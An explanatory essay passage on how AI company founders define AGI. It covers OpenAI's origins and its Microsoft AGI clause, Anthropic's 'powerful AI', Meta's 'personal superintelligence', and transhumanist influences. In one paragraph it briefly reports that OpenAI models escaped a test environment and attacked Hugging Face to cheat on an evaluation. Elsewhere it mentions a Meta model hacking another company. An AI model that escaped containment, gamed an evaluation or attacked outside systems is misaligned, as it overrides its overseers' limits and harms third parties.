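In August, Hassabis handed over day-to-day management of Google DeepMind to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He told the *Journal* that one of the first things he would do with AGI was sit down with it and some great human scientists to work out the next level of physics.

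In February 2026, 程 reports, Hassabis proposed testing for AGI by giving an AI all scientific knowledge from before 1901 and seeing whether it could work out by itself what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity and the explanation of the photoelectric effect. The cutoff is meant to prevent the AI from repeating an answer it has read. It would be hard to enforce, because today's models learn from huge amounts of modern text and far less survives from before 1901. The AI would also start with less evidence than Einstein, who used photoelectric measurements that Philipp Lenard published in 1902.

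The Einstein test measures originality far better than breadth. A system built only for theoretical physics might pass, while almost every human would fail. Legg asks only that a machine match what people can typically do, which corresponds to Competent AGI, whereas Hassabis wants it to do everything human brains have shown they can do, including Einstein's. A machine could therefore meet Legg's standard years before it met Hassabis's, so a forecast of two to three years is much bolder by Hassabis's standard.

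## OpenAI's pursuit of AGI and its contract with Microsoft

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that hoped to build AGI before Google did. Its founders included Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator; Elon Musk, who had tried to buy DeepMind the year before; Greg Brockman, who had just left the payments company Stripe; and Ilya Sutskever, a researcher they recruited from Google. Their motives are unusually well documented because Altman had blogged about AGI before OpenAI existed and Musk's later lawsuit made many of their emails public.

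### Fear of AGI and fear of Google

In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to appear but less likely to kill everyone. A machine might get rid of people without any ill will, he wrote, much as people wash bacteria off their hands, because the resources people need could be useful for most goals. Altman adopted this argument almost unchanged from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who had developed it within the transhumanist movement. He recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject.

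Altman wrote that if something fitter displaced humanity, evolution would in some sense be working as designed. Unlike Moravec, who was cheerful about the prospect, he felt as a human being that "we should fight it".

Altman found it extremely hard to believe that superhuman machine intelligence would never arrive, but he thought it difficult to hold strong opinions about whether it was ten or a hundred years away. He was also unsure about methods, writing, "We could be completely off track, or we could be one algorithm away." He took the second possibility seriously for the same reason Bostrom had given in 1998, that the cortex might do most of its work with a single general learning procedure.

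On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In the emails indexed by the archive Tech Emails, he asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", and a month later he described the mission as building the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment". He wanted to begin with seven to ten people. A foundation would own the technology, and a five-person board, which he hoped would include Bill Gates, would decide how to use it for the good of the world when that was not obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

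Altman thought AGI could kill everyone, yet he proposed building it. His case rested on one premise, that nobody could stop its development, and his email gives no argument for it. If the premise is true, the only choice is who builds AGI first, and a careful laboratory is better than a careless one. But if governments might have prevented the race, a new laboratory adds another competitor to it. Yudkowsky's institute later accepted much the same account of the danger but campaigned for a halt.

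The founders also thought their version would be safer. In an interview at OpenAI's launch, Altman argued that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs could likewise contain the occasional bad actor. In his view, nothing would counteract a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else. *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on the website of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, objected that this assumes somebody will be "using" a superhuman intelligence, as if it were a microwave. If owners can't control their AIs, distributing AI widely won't protect people from bad owners.

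In January 2016 a correspondent sent Musk the same essay, and Sutskever conceded part of its argument. He wrote to the other founders that if AI improved itself very suddenly, and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help any unscrupulous person with enough hardware. It would therefore make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should share in the benefits, and that sharing the science was useful in the meantime for recruiting. Musk answered, "Yup". Some of the laboratory's leaders thus took something like Good's intelligence explosion seriously enough to plan around it from the first weeks.

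Google's lead worried Musk more than anything else. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, all the computers and all the talent for AI. In February 2016 he emailed Brockman that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and that it would be really bad news if it won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Hassabis did imagine a single project with no serious rivals. A later email to Musk expressed agreement with his concern that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". People can have these fears without any interest in transcending the human body, but they must believe that AGI is possible and that whoever has it first may dominate everyone else. Few people outside the circles that read Bostrom and Yudkowsky believed this in 2015.

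In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled coming to AI through Turing's 1950 paper, which he read when he was learning to program. He was more interested in Turing's "child machine", which would learn, than in the imitation game. A programmer normally has to understand the solution to a problem before writing the program, but a machine that learned might solve problems that no person had solved. Brockman hoped that it could help even with questions like how people might get along better as a society.

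At Harvard, Brockman asked his professors for AI research projects, and they showed him language programs that depended on hand-written rules. He decided that this was not what Turing had been talking about. He changed his mind about the field after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet did strikingly well at recognising images and his cleverest college friends began to work on such networks. While at Stripe, he also ran a weekly reading group on AI safety, which discussed thought experiments posted online. He wanted to help AI go slightly better than it would have without him. Brockman gave this account more than ten years later, while promoting a new model, but it is specific, and by this account Turing was at least as important to him as any transhumanist.

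### Musk, Page and the lawsuit

Musk told a court in Oakland in April 2026, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). The word, usually spelled "speciesist", means someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had answered that this would be fine as long as artificial intelligence survived. Musk said he then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and decided on an open-source non-profit.

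Musk told this story while he was suing OpenAI, and it concerns a private conversation at least ten years earlier. Roytburg dates the conversation to 2015, but Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates it to 2013. Page's beliefs are better documented than the effect of his remark. Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* describes Page arguing passionately that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in "cosmic evolution" and that it would be wrong to restrain it, according to a passage from *The Wall Street Journal* repeated in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Altman's first email to Musk about the project mentions Google, but not Page's philosophy.

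Page's position is close to Moravec's view that machines are our rightful successors. If Musk's memory is right, he co-founded OpenAI partly because this transhumanist idea horrified him. But Musk holds another transhumanist idea. He testified that Neuralink, his brain-chip company, aims at AI safety through "AI-human symbiosis".

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million. By 2017 the founders had realised that a non-profit could not raise enough money to build advanced AI, and they discussed adding a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be its chief executive and hold majority control. He did not get his way and left in 2018, then founded the rival company xAI in 2023. In 2024 he sued, claiming that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. OpenAI's lawyers called this sour grapes. They argued that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a non-profit forever and that Musk sued because he could not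 have sole control. An email that OpenAI has published complicates Musk's side. In November 2015, before the launch, he told Altman that an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better than Altman's plan for a non-profit alone.

The jury deliberated for two hours on 18 May 2026 and found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury applied a three-year time limit and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose (Fortune, 2026). Musk said in a statement that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

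Altman told the same jury that part of the reason for starting OpenAI was that "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". This helped his defence, since the person he had in mind by 2017 was Musk. It also matches what he wrote to Musk in 2015, before their dispute.

### How transhumanist OpenAI's founders are

Transhumanism is a view about what people should do to themselves, so neither wanting AGI nor talking about the singularity makes someone a transhumanist. The best evidence about whether Altman is one is *The Merge*, an essay he wrote in 2017, while OpenAI was still a small non-profit. He predicted that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces would all arrive unless humanity destroyed itself first. He reasoned that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so people and machines should become one team. He called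 such a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he wrote, people might turn out to be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts up a computer and is then no longer needed.

Altman was recommending that people change what they are, as well as predicting it, but his reason was defensive. Kurzweil looked forward to merging with machines because of what he would become, whereas Altman, like Musk with Neuralink, proposed it so that machines would not push people aside. He used "merge" very loosely. It could mean electrodes in the brain, or that "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". He thought the merge had already begun with phones and social media feeds, and complained that these had made him angrier and ruined his attention span. The essay is good evidence of what Altman believed in 2017 but much weaker evidence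 of why he had helped found OpenAI two years earlier.

By June 2025 Altman was treating the merge as optional. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he expected that brain-computer interfaces might come soon after some breakthrough in the 2030s and that at least some people would choose to "plug in", while many would go on living much as before. Most of the essay is closer to Good than to Kurzweil. Altman wrote that scientists do research faster with AI and that some of this research improves AI, which he called a "larval version" of machines improving themselves. He also described a second loop, in which robots build the factories and data centres that produce more robots. He called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" before anything else.

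Altman's remark on a podcast in July 2026 sounds bolder but is less informative. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said, and Axios also quoted him as saying, "I've been waiting for this my whole life." The second sentence shows that he had long cared about the idea, but the meaning of the first depends on how he defines the singularity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasted Kurzweil's unmistakable break, after which nobody can predict technological progress, with Altman's gradual change, which begins while people are still in control and life seems normal. By Altman's definition, almost any new AI ability could count as another sign that the singularity has arrived.

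OpenAI's models had just escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not a singularity, because the models were still pursuing a task people had set and OpenAI could shut them down. Jackson and Altman could both be right, because Jackson was asking whether machines had become independent and Altman was talking about how fast they were improving.

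The weakest evidence is Brockman's appeal to Kurzweil in the Stratechery interview. Asked how language models should store memories, Brockman said that technological progress looks exponential from a distance and, up close, like one change of method after another, a view he credited to Kurzweil. An engineer can agree with Kurzweil about how technology progresses without sharing his transhumanist hopes, such as microscopic robots in the bloodstream.

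On 1 May 2026, however, Altman wrote that the company wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", and "not entities to replace them". The Nation (2026) contrasted this with "The Merge" and interpreted it as an attempt to calm people worried about their jobs. The two statements are more compatible than the magazine suggests, because a merge is meant to prevent replacement and transhumanists also favour augmenting people. Brockman went further in the interview, saying that human judgement, oversight and control must be kept forever, and that people are valuable because they have feelings, whatever tasks they can do. Although OpenAI would naturally like the public to hear this, it is hard to reconcile with Moravec's picture of machines as heirs.

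In the 2015 emails in which they planned the laboratory, Altman and Musk discussed Google, safety, pay and who should be in charge. They did not discuss living longer or joining with machines. At that stage, OpenAI's founders mainly took from transhumanism the argument that superhuman AI was possible, decisive and dangerous. Altman's interest in changing human beings appears in writing only later.

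### What the charter's definition requires

OpenAI published a charter in April 2018 that commits it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", but most of these terms are open to interpretation.

"Highly autonomous" rules out a program that needs somebody to direct each step, such as a chatbot that answers questions, however good its work is. But autonomy comes in degrees, and the charter does not specify how long a system must work alone or how often it may ask for help. Morris and colleagues at DeepMind avoided this problem by grading autonomy separately.

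The definition also uses the plural "systems" and does not require any one of them to be general. Suppose one program did accounts better than any accountant, another drove trucks, a third wrote software, and so on through most of the economy. Together they would outperform humans at most economically valuable work, even though each was narrow AI. Nothing in the definition excludes such a collection, though a reader could argue that the word "general" in the name does.

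The charter's phrase "outperform humans" does not specify whether the comparison is with an average worker or with the best one, who is much harder to outperform. Morris and colleagues read it as requiring performance close to that of the top 1 per cent of skilled adults.

The charter does not specify how to measure "most" work, and whether a machine counts as AGI can depend on whether the measure is jobs or wages. In an economy of 100 workers, 60 might earn $30,000 a year and 40 might earn $120,000. A machine that outperforms only the 60 lower-paid workers can do most of the jobs, but those jobs account for $1.8 million of the $6.6 million in wages, or 27 per cent. A machine that outperforms only the other 40 can do a minority of the jobs, but those jobs account for 73 per cent of the wages.

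"Economically valuable" is also hard to apply. Much paid work is physical, so a strict reading requires robots that can nurse patients and repair roofs. OpenAI has not always used so strict a standard, since Fortune (2025) reports that its public definition covers "cognitive tasks". The phrase also leaves out unpaid work, such as bringing up one's own children. Prices change, too, once machines can do a job. If a program translates documents for almost nothing, people will soon pay very little for translation, and it will make up a smaller share of economically valuable work. More of the remaining value will then come from work that machines still do badly. A machine could therefore improve every year without getting much closer to "most", unless somebody fixes the list of work at a particular date.

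Definitions that do not mention the economy, such as those of Legg and Hutter or Hassabis, avoid these problems. Tests that ignore the economy can produce a different result for the same machine. A program that talks like a person but cannot do a job would pass Turing's test and fail the charter's. A machine that passed Hassabis's Einstein test but was useless at everything else would also fail the charter's test, because it would do only a tiny fraction of the economy's work.

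Describing AGI to Stratechery, Brockman said he wanted a system that can learn from its user and adapt to what the user needs. He thought it a detail whether the system did so by changing its network or by writing notes to itself. The charter does not require such learning, so a machine that never learned anything new after its training could count as AGI if it already did enough jobs well. Brockman said the founders had once expected a point in time that everyone would agree was AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

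A vague definition of AGI is a bigger problem in a contract worth billions of dollars than in a charter. By the time Brockman gave this interview, OpenAI had spent almost seven years in a contract with Microsoft that depended on the term.

### The agreement that was to end with AGI

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI explained that it needed a lot of capital for computing power and that building a product to earn it would change its focus. So it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects this wording and later versions of it.

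Under this arrangement, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse if OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, that decision belonged to OpenAI's board alone. This suited the charter's purpose, since a non-profit that had promised AGI to all of humanity could hardly sell it to one company in advance. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine imagined the board paying protesting investors the limited return it owed them, then going back to running a superintelligence for everyone's benefit.

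Microsoft had reason to want a firmer test, and it seems to have got one. The technology news site The Information reported in December 2024 that, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Those profits came to about $100 billion.

The $100 billion threshold makes little sense as a definition of intelligence but much more as protection for investors. A company could reach it with narrow products that sold well, while a machine that could do any intellectual work might fall short if several competitors had equally good machines and drove the price down to the cost of electricity. But the threshold is the sum investors were owed, so OpenAI would need systems that could earn enough to pay Microsoft in full before it could use a declaration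 of AGI to walk away. The reported wording requires only the ability to generate the profits, however, so the companies could still have argued about a forecast of future earnings.

The two companies rewrote the agreement on 28 October 2025, as part of the deal that turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Microsoft took a stake of about 27 per cent, worth some $135 billion. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration. If the panel said no, nothing would change. If it said yes, three things would happen:

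1. OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft.
2. Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its cloud service, Azure, would no longer be the only one through which other companies' software could call on OpenAI's models.
3. Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise run until 2030.

Microsoft would, however, keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that counted as AGI, whereas in 2019 OpenAI had offered only technology that came before AGI. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI by itself or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it had to stay below a limit on computing power, though this was set far above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the day.

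The panel addressed who would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, but did less to clarify what would count as AGI. Neither company's announcement included the contractual definition, so outsiders could not tell whether the experts would be judging a machine's abilities or OpenAI's finances. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. In a joint statement that day, Microsoft and OpenAI said they had changed neither the contract's definition of AGI nor the procedure for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, but they still did not reveal the definition.

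Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison and The Verge both concluded from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied, as did Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*.

| | If the panel had verified AGI under the October 2025 terms | If OpenAI reaches AGI under the April 2026 terms |
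|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Ends | Continues through 2030, up to the cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Continues through 2032 | Continues through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | Ends | Had already ended in April 2026 |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | End | Not stated in the announcement |

*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news story, reports that Microsoft receives 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue. If OpenAI took in $50 billion a year from 2028 to 2030, that share would be $10 billion a year, or $30 billion in total. Under the October terms, Microsoft would have lost all of it if a panel had verified AGI at the end of 2027. Under the April terms, Microsoft would still receive the money unless the payments reached a cap first. The companies have not disclosed the size of the cap.

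### Why both companies gave it up

In its announcement, OpenAI gave flexibility, certainty and greater predictability as the reasons for the change. Neither company has said which of them wanted to remove the clause, or why, but the terms suggest that both stood to gain.

The clause had always been a risk for Microsoft. OpenAI stood to gain financially from a finding that it had built AGI, Microsoft stood to lose as much, and until October 2025 OpenAI alone made that decision. Fortune reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. The panel reduced that risk, but as models improved, an honest panel became more likely to agree that OpenAI had built AGI. The April terms guarantee payments to Microsoft through 2030, subject to the cap, and end Microsoft's obligation to share its own revenue with OpenAI.

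OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early. By then, a declaration of AGI would have achieved much less for it than in 2019, since Microsoft would keep the models anyway. The most valuable thing OpenAI could still gain was freedom from Microsoft's exclusivity, and it could not comfortably wait for a panel of experts to grant it. In February, Amazon had announced plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and distribute its platform for managing AI agents, and Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute the deal. The April agreement let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider immediately. OpenAI was also moving towards selling shares to the public, and investors would have found it difficult to value a company whose largest partnership depended on a secret definition of AGI.

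The analysts Foley consulted thought each company was now less tied to the other. Wes Miller thought the change would help distract regulators concerned about Microsoft locking in its customers. He also saw it as an admission that neither company was clearly in the lead any more. David Berry pointed out that Microsoft could now choose the best models from several suppliers, while OpenAI would have to be the best to attract cloud providers. Microsoft was already working with Anthropic, which Berry thought was arguably the new industry leader.

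## How Anthropic and Meta describe the aim

Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020. In 2021 he, his sister Daniela and several OpenAI colleagues founded Anthropic to build advanced AI with more attention to its dangers. Amodei calls the goal "powerful AI". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls his goal "personal superintelligence".

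### Powerful AI

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay on what could go right with AI, Amodei wrote that he disliked the term AGI because it was imprecise and had gathered hype and "sci-fi baggage". He gave similar reasons for having said little about AI's benefits before. He thought that AI leaders often talked about the world after AGI like prophets leading their people to salvation, that companies praising their own technology could sound like propagandists, and that talk of uploaded minds and space exploration made the subject seem like "a fantasy for a narrow subculture". He didn't name the subculture, but the description fits the Extropians.

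Amodei defined powerful AI as a model, probably similar in form to today's language models, with six properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
2. It can do anything a person can do remotely with text, sound, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet, and does it more skilfully than the most capable people in the world.
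3. It can take a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and complete it alone, asking for clarification as a smart employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each thinking and acting about 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.
6. The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do.

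He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A million copies running at 10 times human speed would do as much thinking as 10 million people, and at 100 times human speed, as much as 100 million. The definitions of AGI from OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't include the number of copies or their speed. A single slow machine with a Nobel laureate's abilities could meet some of those definitions but not his definition of powerful AI.

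The second property is also very demanding. Morris and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a scale whose top level, superintelligence, is a general system that outperforms everyone. Amodei gave up the term AGI, but he described a machine more capable than most definitions of AGI require.

Amodei rejected the idea that such a machine would transform the world within days, which is what he took "the Singularity" to mean. Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds when something else is scarce. For example, more pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes. Amodei asked the same about intelligence and listed what might limit it: the speed of experiments, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and habits, and physics. Max More had presented much of this argument to the Extropians in 1998. Amodei added that intelligence would make it possible to get around some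 of these limits over time, for example through new laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments.

### A familiar list of benefits

Amodei, who had worked in biology and neuroscience, estimated that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He reasoned that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. If a shortage of talent is the limit, millions of brilliant virtual biologists might make such discoveries ten times as often. He doubted that the rate could rise a hundredfold, because some discoveries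 depend on earlier ones and experiments take time.

The estimate depends on how much of the delay came from a shortage of ideas. Discoveries look obvious in hindsight, which exaggerates that share, and some also had to wait for cheaper instruments. New medicines then have to pass trials. Amodei thought these would go faster for drugs that work very well, as they did for the Covid vaccines, but Isomorphic Labs had not begun its first human trial five years after DeepMind spun it off.

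His predictions overlap heavily with what transhumanists had wanted for decades:

| Transhumanist hope | What Amodei expects within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI |
|---|---|
| An end to ageing | A lifespan of about 150, and perhaps later as long as people want |
| Control over the body | "Biological freedom" over weight, appearance and reproduction |
| Freedom from suffering | Cures or prevention for most physical and mental illness |
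| A mind of one's own choosing | Better mood, focus and cognitive abilities, and more moments of joy and insight |
| Mind uploading | Almost certainly possible in principle, but probably not in this period |
| Life beyond the Earth | No prediction |

The claim about lifespan is the most ambitious and has the weakest support. Amodei argued that life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, so another doubling would be "on trend". But he acknowledged that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially among children, which is a different problem from slowing ageing. As evidence on ageing itself, he cited some drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent and some turtles that live for 200 years. He also conceded that even if scientists doubled the human lifespan within ten years, they might not know it by then.

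Most of this programme is transhumanist, but Amodei justified it in humanitarian terms. He hoped his friends' children would grow up to think of disease as people now think of scurvy. He presented uploading as a side issue and said he wanted a pace of change society could absorb. But he broke his own rule about science fiction by ending with Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, an advanced society whose values he thought most people would come to share.

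### The same machine as a danger

Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that Amodei published a companion essay about the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on 26 January 2026. In it, Amodei repeated his definition of powerful AI, which he thought might be only one or two years away. He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He wrote that a national security adviser would worry that these people might have hostile aims, help terrorists, or help a dictator or company seize power. Even if they were peaceful, they might put most people out of work or change the world too quickly for anyone to adjust.

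Some of the benefits from the first essay reappear under that last heading. Attempts to make people more intelligent might also make them unstable or hungry for power. Uploads might help humanity "transcend its physical limitations", but they carried risks that Amodei found disquieting. In a note, he said that an essay about similar worries by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had affected him profoundly when he read it on its release 25 years earlier. Joy, who wrote it after hearing Kurzweil's predictions, wanted researchers to give up whole areas of technology, which Amodei thought too pessimistic.

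He took a similar view of people who expect AI to destroy humanity. They usually argue that a machine trained on many tasks will learn that power helps with all of them, and will therefore seek it. Amodei objected that this assumes a machine with one narrow goal, whereas language models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text. But he agreed that training a model is more like growing something than building it, and that some models will behave in strange and destructive ways. This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's premise that developers cannot choose a machine's goals, but they concluded from it that catastrophe was nearly certain, whereas Amodei concluded that it was a real possibility.

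Amodei also came to give more weight to machines that improve machines. In 2024 he expected this to matter less than readers might imagine, because of the other limits on progress. By 2026 AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, and he thought one generation of models might build the next by itself within one or two years. Good described this process in 1965. Amodei did not expect it to remove the limits outside computing.

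Altman had assumed in 2015 that nobody could stop AI. Amodei argued that the method for building it is simple, so if one company stopped, others would build it nearly as fast, and if democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He saw no way to enforce a worldwide halt. Yet he wanted democracies to deny those countries advanced chips, and thought that existing export controls mostly worked. If governments can track chips well enough for that, a treaty to halt AI might be somewhat easier to enforce than he supposed. However, he expected the controls to gain only a few years, and a treaty would also need China's consent.

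### Anthropic and effective altruism

Amodei's humanitarian language has a source outside transhumanism in effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence and calculation to do as much good as they can, above all with their donations. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* lists Anthropic's links to the movement. Dario Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark signed a public pledge to give at least 10 per cent of their income to effective charities. Ben Mann, another co-founder, published a blog post in 2019 headed "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's main organisations, the charity evaluator GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, which commissioned Muehlhauser's study of early AI forecasts. Transformer is itself connected to the movement, since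 its main funder is the successor to Open Philanthropy.

Anthropic hired Karnofsky in January 2025 without announcing it, and a spokesperson confirmed the appointment when Fortune (2025) asked. That year Daniela Amodei told *Wired* that she was no expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the term and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Her claim to be no expert is hard to believe, since she is married to Karnofsky. She later said, more plausibly, that she was like someone who shares some of a political ideology without belonging to a party. Rejecting the label since 2022 is weak evidence of what anyone believes, because it became an embarrassment that year, when the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist and an investor in Anthropic, collapsed in a huge fraud.

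Effective altruism is distinct from transhumanism, since many of its donors pay for malaria nets, but effective altruists took much of their concern about AI from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Jaan Tallinn, who had given money to the Singularity Institute, was an early investor in Anthropic.

### Meta's change of words

Zuckerberg came to AGI much later, through products. In January 2024 he announced that Meta's long-term vision was to "build general intelligence, open source it responsibly" and make it widely available, as Silicon Republic's *Meta focuses research efforts on ‘general intelligence’ AI* (2024) reported. Asked by The Verge what general intelligence meant, he said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition". According to Axios' *Meta's "general intelligence" quest* (2024), he cared less about whether it meant human-level or far beyond than about its breadth, including reasoning and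 intuition. At about the same time, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an audience in Davos that AGI was not imminent.

In a passage of the interview reposted on Slashdot, Zuckerberg gave commercial reasons for the aim. He said that Meta needed general intelligence to build the products it wanted, and that it was important to say so because many of the best researchers want to work on ambitious problems. The Star's *Meta joins rivals in pursuit of human-level AI* (2024) treated recruitment as the main purpose of the announcement. Constellation Research's *Meta's Zuckerberg lays out AI vision with heavy dose of open source* describes the products as assistants for users, AI versions of online creators, sales agents for businesses, and smart glasses that see and hear what the wearer does.

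By 30 July 2025, Meta had given the goal a new name in a short letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that everyone should have a personal one to help them reach their goals, be better friends and become the people they aspire to be. He contrasted this with unnamed rivals who wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and have humanity live on a dole. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because Altman had described OpenAI's mission with the phrase "individual empowerment" ten years earlier.

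Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open source. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, saw this as a sign that Meta might retreat from its promised openness. Zuckerberg gave safety as the reason, but a company spending heavily on a model also has a financial reason not to give it away.

The new name suited Meta's business. The company was recruiting researchers from its rivals for a unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and a grander goal might attract them. The word "personal" distinguished Meta from companies that sold AI to businesses, and Zuckerberg predicted that people would spend less time in productivity software, which Meta sells little of. An assistant that has detailed information about its user would also be valuable to a company that depends on targeted advertising. Most of what the letter describes, such as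 helping someone be a better friend, would not require superintelligence in the usual sense.

Zuckerberg developed the idea in an August 2026 essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, in which he asks whether a few institutions will control superintelligence or everyone will have it. He told Axios that he worried more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks other people discussed. He also argued that delaying American models by even a month could help foreign ones get ahead. Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company.

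Critics read the essay as a business document. PPC Land, a trade publication for advertisers, counted 23 uses of the phrase "balance of power" and none of the word "advertising", though advertising had brought Meta $59.36 billion in one quarter and was paying for the computers. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, complained that Zuckerberg never defined superintelligence and called the essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy". This reading explains the timing and the omissions well, but Zuckerberg may also believe what he wrote, since a sincere executive would also tend to favour a philosophy that suited the company.

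### Better evidence than vocabulary

Zuckerberg uses Bostrom's word "superintelligence" and Amodei avoids such terms, but Amodei's aims are closer to transhumanism. He hopes for lives of 150 years and redesigned moods, while Zuckerberg, in his letter, offers help with everyday life through a pair of glasses. Other founders describe similar machines differently. Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023 with the stated aim of understanding the true nature of the universe. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence that year, with a safe superintelligence as its only intended product.

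People's sacrifices are better evidence of their motives than their statements. Facebook lost DeepMind to Google partly because Zuckerberg did not put AI first, so he was evidently not pursuing a lifelong dream of AGI. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which Transformer valued at about $5.4 billion each in early 2026. Keeping that pledge would be much stronger evidence of humanitarian motives than any essay, although each would still have more than a billion dollars.

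Amodei does not hide the commercial side either. In a note to "The Adolescence of Technology" he put the value of all labour at $60 trillion a year and imagined an AI company that supplied labour at 20 per cent of the human cost and had a quarter of the market. Its revenue would be

$60 trillion × 0.20 × 0.25 = $3 trillion a year.

A company could pursue that sum with the same country of geniuses that Amodei wants to put to work on cancer.

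## The argument that transhumanism drives the AGI race

The prospect of $3 trillion a year in revenue could explain why companies compete to build AGI now, but hardly any investor expected such sums when DeepMind and OpenAI started. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres attribute the race to the founders' beliefs. Their paper "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the journal First Monday in April 2024, traces the race to transhumanism and six related ideologies, and those ideologies to eugenics.

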